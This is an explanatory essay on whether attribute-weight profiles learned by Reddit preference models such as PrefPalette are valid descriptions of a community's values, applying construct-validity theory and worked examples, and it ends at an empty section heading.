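# Are learned attribute-weight profiles valid descriptions of what a group values?

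## What is an attribute-weight profile, and what would make it valid?

An attribute-weight profile is a list of attributes, such as humour, politeness or tradition, each with a number that represents how much it counts in a group's judgements. Researchers infer these numbers from the group's recorded choices rather than asking its members for them. They train a preference model on the choices to predict which of two items people will prefer, then average the weights the model has learned for each attribute.

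One such profile describes r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people ask and answer questions about history. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Reddit votes to weigh nineteen attributes. For r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation had the largest weights and security and power the smallest, and the published summary is that scholarly communities "prioritize verbosity and stimulation". For this claim about people to be true, the weights have to reflect what drives the model's predictions, and "verbosity" and "stimulation" have to be accurate names for what the model picks up in a comment. Votes have to depend on what members think of a comment, rather than when it appeared or how many people saw it. What members think of comments on one forum also has to be evidence of what they care about elsewhere.

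### From votes to scores

Many preference models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The model gives each item a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a model scores a long answer about Roman roads at 2.0 and a short one at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the long answer wins 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 wins in 100. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

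Li and colleagues count the comment with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the preferred one, and train the model to minimise a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that comment. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the long answer won and 1.70 if the short one did. Over many pairs, minimising the penalty moves the scores towards the pattern of votes. But training depends only on the gap between the two comments' total scores. Two models could divide those totals among the attributes differently and fit the votes equally well, so the weights are already an inference from the votes rather than a record of what voters did.

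### Preferences, norms and values

A preference here is a judgement that one item is better than another, as when a member reads two answers and likes the longer one. A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group ought to behave, such as the expectation on r/AskHistorians that answers be thorough. A value is broader than either. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who named ten values, defined them by five features, which *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) lists. Values are concepts or beliefs, they concern desirable end states or behaviour, they hold across situations, they guide how people choose and evaluate, and people rank them by importance.

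| Value | What a person who holds it cares about |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence that society recognises |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
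| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with |
| Tradition | The customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that would upset others or break social rules |
| Security | The safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself |

These ten make up just over half of the attributes in Li and colleagues' model. The other nine, which they call sociolinguistic norms, are styles of communication: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The r/AskHistorians claim therefore combines a style, verbosity, with a value, stimulation. A liking for verbosity could be just a local rule about good answers, but saying that a group values stimulation in Schwartz's sense is a much stronger claim. Stimulation ranks high in several communities, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model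 has learned that intellectually engaging content wins votes. It is reasonable for voters to like such content, but that is not obviously what Schwartz meant by stimulation.

A profile only partly meets Schwartz's requirement that people rank their values. The weights in this model are attention weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one across the attributes, so they do express relative importance. But all nineteen attributes share that total, so more weight on sarcasm leaves less for tradition and the other attributes. Schwartz's ranking contains no such trade-off between a style and a value. The requirement that values hold across situations is harder to meet, because votes on one forum record one kind of situation.

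It is also unclear whose values a profile would describe. Borenstein and colleagues, who estimate Schwartz's values from the text of Reddit posts, say that they study communities and how these operate, and that they do not directly measure members' cultural backgrounds. This caution is sensible, because the members of a forum can consistently reward comments by standards that few of them would apply elsewhere in their lives.

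### Four readings of one profile

People can take the r/AskHistorians profile to mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. It describes the model: on this forum's data, the trained model relies most on verbosity and stimulation.
2. It describes what predicts votes: long and stimulating comments tend to win.
3. It describes what members reward: members vote for comments because they are long and stimulating.
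4. It describes what members value: stimulation, say, is a priority of theirs, and they would show it outside the vote as well.

A researcher can test a claim about the model using only the model, by changing an attribute and seeing whether the predictions change. Testing a claim about prediction requires votes that the model has not seen, and forecasts of those votes should be better with the attribute than without it. It does not matter why the attribute predicts votes. Long answers may win because the people who write them know more, but length would still predict the votes.

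To show that members reward length itself, the evidence has to separate length from whatever tends to accompany it, ideally by showing members a longer and a shorter version of the same answer. If moderators delete short answers before many people can vote, a large weight on verbosity may be an artefact, a pattern that comes from the platform, the data processing or the model rather than from the group. The evidence also has to show whether members reward or punish the attribute, because an attention weight cannot be negative and a large one is compatible with either. Borenstein and colleagues faced a similar problem with text, since a post can concern a value and oppose it. They trained a second model to classify stance and found a very negative stance towards conformity in the Vegan subreddit, which they could not have learned by counting how often conformity comes up.

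The claim about values needs evidence other than votes. In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may indicate local popularity more than what people think desirable, and that practitioners may take the learned attributes for objective truths. Elsewhere they are less cautious, presenting a table of average attention weights as showing which communities "most/least value" an attribute. This is the strongest reading of a profile, but average attention weights are the kind of number that supports only the weakest.

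In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) holds that stronger claims in psychological research on language models need more evidence and must also meet the requirements of weaker claims. This rule also suits attribute-weight profiles. If the weights had no effect on the model's predictions, a profile might still match a group's values by luck, but the votes would give us no reason to believe it.

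### Construct validity

A group's values are what psychologists call a construct, something unobservable that a measure is meant to capture. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how a researcher could defend such an interpretation when no single criterion can establish whether it is correct.

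Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because a test of academic ambition might yield the same correlation. They then imagine that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, though a test of ambition should correlate with both. These further findings support the anxiety interpretation and weaken the ambition one. A preference model's accuracy in predicting votes is like the initial 0.50 correlation, in that it is only the first piece of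 evidence about what the model measures.

A construct's nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl called it, is the set of laws, often only statistical, that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The construct gets all its meaning from these laws. For the claim that r/AskHistorians values stimulation, a network might include the predictions that its members score higher than other Reddit users on stimulation in a questionnaire, and that they pick unfamiliar topics over familiar ones on other forums. Researchers may prefer a different network, but somebody has to propose one, because people who define a construct differently can disagree about what the same evidence shows. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince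 the first that it doesn't.

Differences between groups also count as evidence. Thurstone and Chave supported their scale of attitudes to the church by showing that church members and people who stayed away scored differently, and Cronbach and Meehl note that failing to find this difference would have seriously challenged the scale. Some profiles also fit what we would expect of a group. For example, supportiveness has its greatest influence in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum. Such a match is good evidence only if somebody wrote down the expectation first. Otherwise it is closer to face validity, which Lin defines as an informal judgement, based on surface inspection, that a measure seems to assess the right thing. Matches are also easier to remember than misses, such as the same analysis's finding that empathy was one of the two most heavily weighted attributes in r/dataisbeautiful,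 a forum for charts.

Validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how one might put bounds on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. At least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant, so the relevant share lies between 36 and 84 per cent. Even bounds this wide would be informative for attribute weights.

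### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. A test can fail on the second count, as when a social intelligence scale correlates too highly with general mental ability to be measuring a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method, so two scores may agree merely because they come from the same kind of instrument. They therefore proposed a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different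 traits, preferably even when the different traits share a method.

Much of the older data failed to show that measures of the same trait correlate more strongly than measures of different traits. In Kelley and Krey's 1934 study, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with scores for courtesy on a word-association test. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, report a better result. Among 178 students who took two different exams, the two sets of reading scores correlated 0.73 and the two sets of mathematics scores 0.67, while reading and mathematics scores correlated only 0.45 to 0.50.

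For profiles, the cases would be communities instead of persons. Across many forums, the learned weight on tradition should correlate more closely with members' answers to questions about tradition than with their answers about conformity. Correlations among the weights cannot replace this test, because all the weights come from one method and sum to one. When one weight rises, the combined total of the others must fall, so some pairs of weights must correlate negatively however the underlying values are related.

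Questionnaires can have validity problems too. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. If a survey and a profile disagree, that alone doesn't show that the profile is wrong.

### Sources of evidence, and a rival view

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treated validity as a single overall judgement of whether evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores and the actions based on it. He allowed that scores may describe groups as well as persons, so this judgement could apply to a measure of a community's values. He divided construct validity into six aspects. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of the American associations AERA, APA and NCME, has a related list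 of five sources of evidence, each of which has a counterpart for profiles.

Evidence from content concerns whether the attributes cover what the group might care about. Li and colleagues mention that their nineteen attributes leave out factual accuracy, which is an obvious omission for r/AskHistorians. Evidence from response processes would show whether voters react to the attribute or to something else. Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the parts of the measure relate to one another as the theory predicts. Campbell and Fiske's correlations are evidence from relations to other variables. The last source is consequences, such as what happens if a company tunes a chatbot to a forum's profile.

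Messick also named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can be affected by something other than the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). In a profile, the first can lead to the second. If accuracy is missing from the list of attributes and accurate answers tend to be long, verbosity may receive weight that belongs to accuracy.

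Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that systems that infer things like a defendant's risk of reoffending are measuring constructs and should face the same tests.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They contrasted this with the prevailing theory, which they thought emphasized meaning and correlation at the expense of existence and causation.

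Suppose that forums with older members give more traditional answers to questionnaires and also upvote formal prose, and that the model's tradition scores mostly pick up formal prose. The weights and questionnaires would agree across forums, and a researcher who looked only for convergence would count this in the profile's favor. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the profile would still be invalid, because regard for tradition played no part in producing the weights. Their standard also raises the question of whether a forum of strangers has any values beyond those of whoever happens to vote, which researchers can put off if they look only at correlations.

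The causal definition is hard to apply because nobody can easily raise a community's regard for tradition and see whether the weight changes. Anyone who accepts the definition will therefore still need the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl describe, especially discriminant evidence, to argue that what the community values causes the weights. If a profile is read as showing what members value, the causal definition seems to be the right target, and testing the network of expected relations seems to be the practical way to get close to it.

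### Reliability and measurement invariance

Reliability is how closely a measure reproduces its results when the sample, the occasion or the training run changes. A measure with low reliability cannot agree closely with other measures. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. To test a profile's reliability, a researcher would retrain the model from another random start, or on another sample of votes, and check whether the same attributes get the largest weights.

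Low reliability limits how strongly a profile can correlate with any other measure. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, sampling error aside. A profile with a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 could correlate at most about 0.63, even if both measured the same construct. High reliability does not establish validity, because if every training run uses the same faulty sarcasm detector, they will all repeat the fault.

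Measurement invariance means that people who stand equally high on a construct have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to, so a score means the same thing in every group. Sireci and Benítez describe a case where this failed. Interviewers asked Spanish and Dutch participants whom they had thought of when rating the importance of family in their lives. The Spanish *familia* includes the extended family, while the Dutch *gezin* covers only the nuclear family, so the two countries' ratings were not comparable even if everyone answered carefully.

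Li and colleagues report that verbosity has its greatest influence in r/AskHistorians and its least in r/NoStupidQuestions. To conclude that r/AskHistorians cares more about verbosity, a researcher needs "verbosity" to mean the same thing in both forums. It may not, because a long answer may be a researched essay in r/AskHistorians and a ramble in r/NoStupidQuestions. The claim that r/AskHistorians puts verbosity above power requires weights that are comparable across attributes within that forum.

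## How does an attention-based preference model produce a profile?

PrefPalette, the model behind the r/AskHistorians profile, takes its structure from research on multi-attribute decision making, which holds that people compare options by breaking each one into attributes, which they weight differently in different situations. Humour, for example, counts for a lot in a comedy club and for little in a news report. Li and colleagues trained the model on Reddit votes rather than questionnaires because people asked about their tastes may give the respectable answer, such as naming a nature documentary when they would rather watch *Love Island*. The model's structure doesn't show that voters think this way, since a model can have weights for tradition and power even if no voter has ever considered either.

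### Teaching small models to recognise attributes

Reddit comments aren't labelled for attributes such as humour or tradition, so Li and colleagues had to create their own training data. They took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits (Reddit communities) and had a large language model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite every comment at five levels of each attribute. This gave them 340,000 rewrites per attribute. Five versions of one comment form ten pairs, which makes 680,000 pairs per attribute and almost 13 million across all nineteen.

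One example is a comment about a symptom that people rarely discuss, rewritten at five levels of supportiveness. At level 1, the writer scolds everyone for laughing at a depressing reality. At level 3, the writer says flatly that the symptom is common and can be a problem. At level 5, the writer warmly thanks the poster for bringing it up.

The method relies on each rewrite keeping the original's meaning, showing the attribute at the requested level, and leaving the other eighteen attributes unchanged. The requested level serves as each rewrite's label in place of a human judgment, so the way Llama expresses "tradition" in the rewrites defines that attribute in every later step.

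For each attribute, they then trained a much smaller model, with about a billion parameters, to put the rewrites in order. This attribute predictor gives a comment y a number r(y), and training minimises the penalty

−log sigmoid(r(higher-level version) − r(lower-level version)).

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty from the previous section, with requested levels in place of votes. The attribute score is sigmoid(r(y)), which lies between 0 and 1.

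### From hidden states to attention weights

The preference model uses each attribute predictor's hidden state, the long list of numbers from which the predictor computes its score, rather than the score itself. A hidden state can carry more information than the score. The humour predictor's hidden state, for instance, may also reflect a comment's length or topic.

Write hᵢ for the hidden state from the predictor of attribute i. Another one-billion-parameter language model processes the post and the comment together and produces a list of its own, h_text. The preference model compares the two and computes a relevance number eᵢ for each attribute:

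eᵢ = w₃ · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂h_text + b₁) + b₂

Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, w₃, b₁ and b₂, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A formula called softmax then turns the relevance numbers into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The model uses these weights to mix the hidden states, adds the mixture to the text representation, and computes a score for the comment:

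h_attr = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

h_combined = h_text + γ h_attr

score = w_p · h_combined + b_p

The number γ controls how much the attribute mixture counts relative to the text. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it along with w_p and b_p. Training again uses the Bradley–Terry penalty, with votes determining which comment in a pair should score higher.

Substituting the first two lines into the third shows what an attention weight does:

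score = w_p · h_text + γ Σᵢ αᵢ(w_p · hᵢ) + b_p

The weight αᵢ multiplies w_p · hᵢ, whose sign determines whether an attribute raises or lowers a comment's score. The term w_p · h_text has no attention weight. If the text representation reflects how funny or long a comment is, these qualities can affect the score without passing through the humour and length attributes.

The weights differ from comment to comment, because they depend on h_text and on the hidden states. To get a profile for community k, Li and colleagues average each weight over that community's N examples:

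Iᵢ(k) = (1/N) Σ αᵢ(x, y)

Here x is the post and y the comment. These averages are the attribute-weight profile.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three attributes, and a long comment on r/AskHistorians gets relevance numbers of 2 for verbosity, 1 for stimulation and 0 for power. The exponentials of these numbers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

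In a second comment, the relevance number for verbosity is 1 instead of 2, and the other two are unchanged. The exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 1.00, and the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Stimulation's weight has risen from 0.24 to 0.42 although its relevance number hasn't changed. A community can therefore seem to care more about stimulation only because the model assigned verbosity lower relevance numbers there.

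If these two comments were the whole dataset, the profile would be 0.54 for verbosity, 0.33 for stimulation and 0.12 for power. The average doesn't show how the weights vary between comments. An attribute that gets 0.2 on every comment has about the same average as one that gets 1.0 on a fifth of the comments and almost nothing on the rest. We might describe communities with these two patterns quite differently.

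With nineteen attributes, an even split would give each a weight of about 0.053. A reader needs that figure to judge a profile, because an attribute can rank first with a weight of only 0.06.

### Training the model to work without attributes

Running nineteen predictors on every new comment is expensive, so Li and colleagues wanted a model that could do without them once it was trained. At random moments in training they leave out the attribute mixture, so that h_combined is just h_text. The probability of leaving it out at step t of T is

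p(t) = min(0.8, t / (0.75T)).

The probability of dropping the attributes starts at zero and reaches its maximum of 0.8 at step 60,000 of 100,000. From then on, the attributes are present only a fifth of the time. Over all of training, they are present about 44 per cent of the time.

The text representation therefore has to contain most of the information the model needs to predict votes. To compute a profile, researchers must switch the predictors back on, because the attention weights can't be computed without their hidden states. These weights describe a part of the model that it needs less and less as training proceeds, which is one reason to test whether the weights explain its predictions.

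### How well the model predicts votes

The votes come from posts and comments from 2022. Li and colleagues report a sample of up to 100,000 pairs of comments per subreddit in their main text but 10,000 in their appendix, which gives a total of about 6.8 million pairs. They set aside 3 per cent of posts for testing and reported accuracy on 45 randomly chosen subreddits. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model picks the comment with more net votes, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

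The researchers compared PrefPalette with four alternatives. One was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they prompted without training it on the votes. They trained the second, a one-billion-parameter model called Dialog-RPT, on the votes using only the text. The third, ValueScope, is a method from earlier research on Reddit norms that adds information about time. The last was a simpler version of PrefPalette that appends the attribute scores to the comment as text and has no attention over hidden states.

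| Model | What it uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A prompt, with no training on votes | 57.9% |
| Dialog-RPT | Text | 80.9% |
| ValueScope | Text and time information | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette-Score | Attribute scores appended as text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | Attribute hidden states combined by attention | 84.9% |

The headline result in the paper's abstract is that PrefPalette beats GPT-4o by 46.6 per cent. This is a relative gain. PrefPalette's accuracy is 84.9 per cent and GPT-4o's is 57.9, a difference of 27.0 percentage points. Dialog-RPT, which has no attributes, already scores 23.0 points above GPT-4o, and time information adds another 2.8. PrefPalette's lead over ValueScope is 1.2 points, or about one more correct pair in every 83, and its lead over the version with appended scores is 0.9. On comments from January 2023, after the training period, PrefPalette's accuracy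 was only 69.3 per cent.

The attributes help, and the improvement is larger than the variation between training runs. But most of the model's success comes from learning which texts win votes, and the time of a comment seems to matter more than all nineteen attributes combined. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the profile is valid.

Accuracy also varies widely between the listed communities, from 69.4 per cent in r/NoStupidQuestions to 91.8 per cent in r/confession. Li and colleagues write that the gains are largest where norms are well established, citing r/AskHistorians (91.6 per cent) and r/confession. Accuracy is high in both, but Dialog-RPT had already reached 89.0 and 89.9 per cent. PrefPalette's gain over ValueScope was 1.1 points in r/AskHistorians and 1.2 in r/unpopularopinion, where PrefPalette's accuracy was only 70.2 per cent. The largest gain among the listed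 communities was 1.7 points, in r/ProgrammerHumor.

Members of r/AskOuija answer questions by posting one letter at a time until the letters spell something. PrefPalette predicts the votes there with 90.6 per cent accuracy, but values such as benevolence and tradition seem unlikely to explain much of that accuracy.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, describe splitting community preferences into interpretable dimensions as one strand of recent work, and then test whether models can recognise what a community approves of at all. They collected 75,000 comments from fifteen subreddits, including r/AskHistorians, and had models separate comments in the top 5 per cent by net votes from those in the bottom 70 per cent. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random comment from the high group above a random one from the low group. The best model they trained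 reached 0.74, and the best prompted model 0.62.

These figures are not comparable with PrefPalette's 84.9 per cent, because the comments date from 2016 and 2017 and the task is different. The two results for Dialog-RPT are also for different models, since Goyal and colleagues used the original release, which scored 0.59, without retraining it. In a comparison relevant to the choice of attributes, they gave three OpenAI models Schwartz's ten values as a framework for judging whether a comment fitted a community's priorities. Compared with a plain prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini, but fell from 0.56 to 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini. The framework helped these models only slightly, if at all. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of it.

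### The published profiles

Li and colleagues present their profiles as two sets of rankings. One takes a community and ranks its attributes:

| Community | What people post there | Largest weights | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Questions about history | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Stories of obeying orders to the letter to cause trouble | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
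| r/RoastMe | Photos of themselves, for others to insult | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Bleak memes about their own lives | Tradition, humour | Formality, assertiveness |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Questions about women's clothes | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/dataisbeautiful | Charts | Stimulation, empathy | Security, achievement |

The other takes an attribute and ranks the communities:

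| Attribute | Community with the largest weight | Community with the smallest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | r/nottheonion | r/RoastMe |
| Directness | r/awfuleverything | r/AskHistorians |
| Sarcasm | r/MaliciousCompliance | r/HighQualityGifs |
| Hedonism | r/femalefashionadvice | r/nottheonion |
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | r/NoStupidQuestions |
| Supportiveness | r/raisedbynarcissists | r/DiWHY |

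Ranking communities by the weight they give one attribute is easy to confuse with ranking the attributes within one community. Of the communities compared, r/nottheonion, a forum for real news stories that sound like satire, gives the most weight to achievement. Achievement could still rank near the bottom of r/nottheonion's own attributes if every community gives it little weight. Neither table includes the weights themselves, so a reader cannot tell whether a community's top attribute is far ahead of the others or barely above 0.053.

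Many entries are unsurprising, such as sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance and directness in r/RoastMe. Li and colleagues connect several of them with earlier research on online communities. For r/AskHistorians, they relate the large weight on verbosity and the small one on directness to the forum's demand for thorough, well-researched answers.

Other entries are strange. Tradition ranks first in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for jokes about misery, and second in r/femalefashionadvice. The paper concludes that support communities emphasise empathy, but the only community in the table with empathy among its top two attributes is r/dataisbeautiful. It is possible to invent an explanation for each of these results. For example, the memes may repeat familiar formats, and the tradition predictor may respond to repetition. If so, "tradition" is the wrong name for the attribute, and the expected entries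 may also have explanations other than the obvious one. The researchers' human check, in which no attribute's correlation with votes was larger than 0.12, did not cover any of these entries.

In five of the six communities, power or security has one of the two smallest weights. Perhaps hardly anyone on Reddit cares about either, or perhaps the hidden states from these two predictors are of little use to the model in any community, whatever its members think. Either way, we can learn little about historians in particular from a small weight on power.

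Stimulation may pose the same kind of problem at the top of the ranking, because an attribute that ranks first in every community can't distinguish one community's values from another's. Li and colleagues also print example predictions from r/humor, r/confession and r/blackmirror, a forum about a television series. Each example lists the three attributes that an attribution analysis found most influential, and stimulation comes first in all three communities.

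These examples also show how easily an interpretation can differ from the results. In their discussion of r/confession, the researchers say the model emphasises empathy and supportiveness, but the three attributes listed for that forum are stimulation, directness and hedonism. They also say the model chose an understanding reply about stolen dentures over a judgemental one containing the phrase "rub it in". In the printed example, members preferred the reply with "rub it in", and the model correctly picked it.

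### Other designs that yield weights

Other preference models also produce weights that could be averaged into a profile, but the weights apply to different things. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM to judge chatbots' answers. They trained it to predict existing ratings of answers on nineteen objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network, the gate, then assigns the objectives non-negative weights that sum to one. The gate receives only the user's prompt, so the weights can differ between a mathematics question and a request for something dangerous, but they are always the same for two answers to the same prompt.

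This makes ArmoRM's weights easier to interpret than PrefPalette's, because everything that affects ArmoRM's score passes through a named objective, whereas in PrefPalette the text can also affect the score directly. In ArmoRM, the difference between the scores of answers A and B is Σ gᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)), where gᵢ is the weight on objective i and rᵢ is the adjusted rating. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness a weight of 0.3, and A's adjusted rating is 0.2 higher than B's on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on correctness. Helpfulness then adds 0.14 to the difference and correctness subtracts 0.03, so A scores 0.11 higher than B.

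Most of ArmoRM's objectives correlate strongly with verbosity. Because its weights cannot be negative, the model could not have cancelled this out, and a weight on helpfulness would have been partly a weight on length. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective, chosen so that the result does not correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. Li and colleagues describe no comparable step for PrefPalette, though verbosity is one of its nineteen attributes and could overlap with others in the same way.

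However, ArmoRM's weights would make a poor profile of a group. The gate depends only on the prompt, so two communities that ask the same questions would get identical profiles, even if they disagreed about every answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, put the differences between people at the centre of their model. They treat each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, a prototype is a point p in the space where the model represents responses, and user i has an ideal point

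a(i) = Σₖ wₖ(i) pₖ,

where the user's weights are again non-negative and sum to one. The model predicts that the user will prefer whichever response lies closer to this point. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is mostly like the first prototype and a little like the second.

One test of PAL used a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, constructed so that a majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With two prototypes, a version of PAL was 92.8 per cent accurate for users in the training data and 91.6 per cent accurate for new users after ten comparisons each. Length determined every preference in this dataset, so we know what the prototypes ought to represent. With real users, someone would have to work out what each prototype represents before we could learn anything about values from the weights.

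Principal components raise a similar problem of naming. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, represented the chosen and the rejected response in each of 550,000 pairs as lists of numbers, and subtracted one from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction works as a scoring rule. To fit their Decomposed Reward Models to a new person, they try each direction on a few of that person's choices and set its weight to

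kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ is the average penalty when direction i predicts the choices alone. This is the same softmax as in PrefPalette, but the input is a measure of predictive success. It also tends to produce flat profiles. A direction with a penalty of 0.3 predicts far better than one with a penalty of 0.9, which is worse than guessing, yet it gets only 1.8 times the weight.

Some directions seem to match recognisable qualities. Among the first hundred directions from one of Luo and colleagues' models, direction 9 was the most accurate on test pairs about humour, at 96.4 per cent. But it also tied for first place on user-friendliness, so it is unclear which label it should have. Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction to identify its attribute. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a direction that separates formal from casual answers could reward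 either.

The weights in PrefPalette, ArmoRM, PAL and the Decomposed Reward Models cannot be negative. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one user can reward a quality that another penalises.

Another option is to let people correct the model's account of them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) automatically derive dimensions of preference suited to a given set of choice problems, each described in ordinary language. In two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on choosing films with 449, steering a preference model towards these dimensions improved its predictions of choices it had not been trained on. The predictions improved further when participants edited what the model had inferred about them. Participants also preferred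 the resulting profiles in direct comparisons.

People can be wrong about the reasons for their choices, so their approval alone would not validate a profile. But the gain in accuracy from their edits suggests that they know something about their own preferences that the model did not capture. Li and colleagues did not ask members of r/2meirl4meirl whether tradition mattered to them.

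## Does a large weight mean that the attribute drives the model's predictions?

Even the weakest reading of a profile, that the model relies most on the attributes with the largest weights, can be false. An attribute's effect on a score depends on both its weight and the number that the weight multiplies, and the published profiles cover only the weights. For r/AskHistorians, PrefPalette puts the largest weights on verbosity and stimulation, but it may rely more on other attributes.

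### What one attribute adds to a score

PrefPalette's score for a comment is a text term plus one term for each attribute. Attribute i's term is its contribution:

cᵢ = γ αᵢ (w_p · hᵢ)

As before, αᵢ is the attention weight, γ scales the whole attribute mixture, and the product w_p · hᵢ can be positive or negative.

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and there are only three attributes:

| Attribute | Weight αᵢ | Product w_p · hᵢ | Contribution cᵢ |
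|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Sarcasm | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.15 |
| Empathy | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

Empathy has the smallest weight but contributes the most to the prediction. Sarcasm has the second-largest weight and counts against the comment. Ranking the attributes by the size of their contributions exactly reverses their ranking by weight.

Li and colleagues could compute these contributions from the model they already have. The closest thing they publish is a set of attribution scores beside six example predictions. For r/humor, the scores are 7.80 for stimulation, 7.67 for empathy and 7.48 for humour. The same scores appear beside a prediction the model got right and one it got wrong, and the examples from the other two forums also repeat their scores. These scores seem to describe a whole forum, so they can't explain why the model preferred one comment to another.

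### Large weights on disliked attributes

Because attention weights cannot be negative, an attribute can rank high in a profile even if it lowers the model's score for a comment. Tradition ranks first in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak memes, which would be less surprising if it lowered comments' scores there.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the word or image region with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its original prediction. If confidence rose instead, the removed feature had been working against the prediction. This happened in 31 per cent of cases for Yelp reviews, 28 per cent for news articles and 40 per cent for questions about images.

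Liu and colleagues also tried multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. The product's sign was wrong in only 2, 3 and 6 per cent of cases. In PrefPalette, the gradient for αᵢ is γ(w_p · hᵢ), so weight times gradient is exactly the contribution cᵢ. This is a good reason to prefer contributions to weights, although sign errors became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their models.

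### Only differences between comments count

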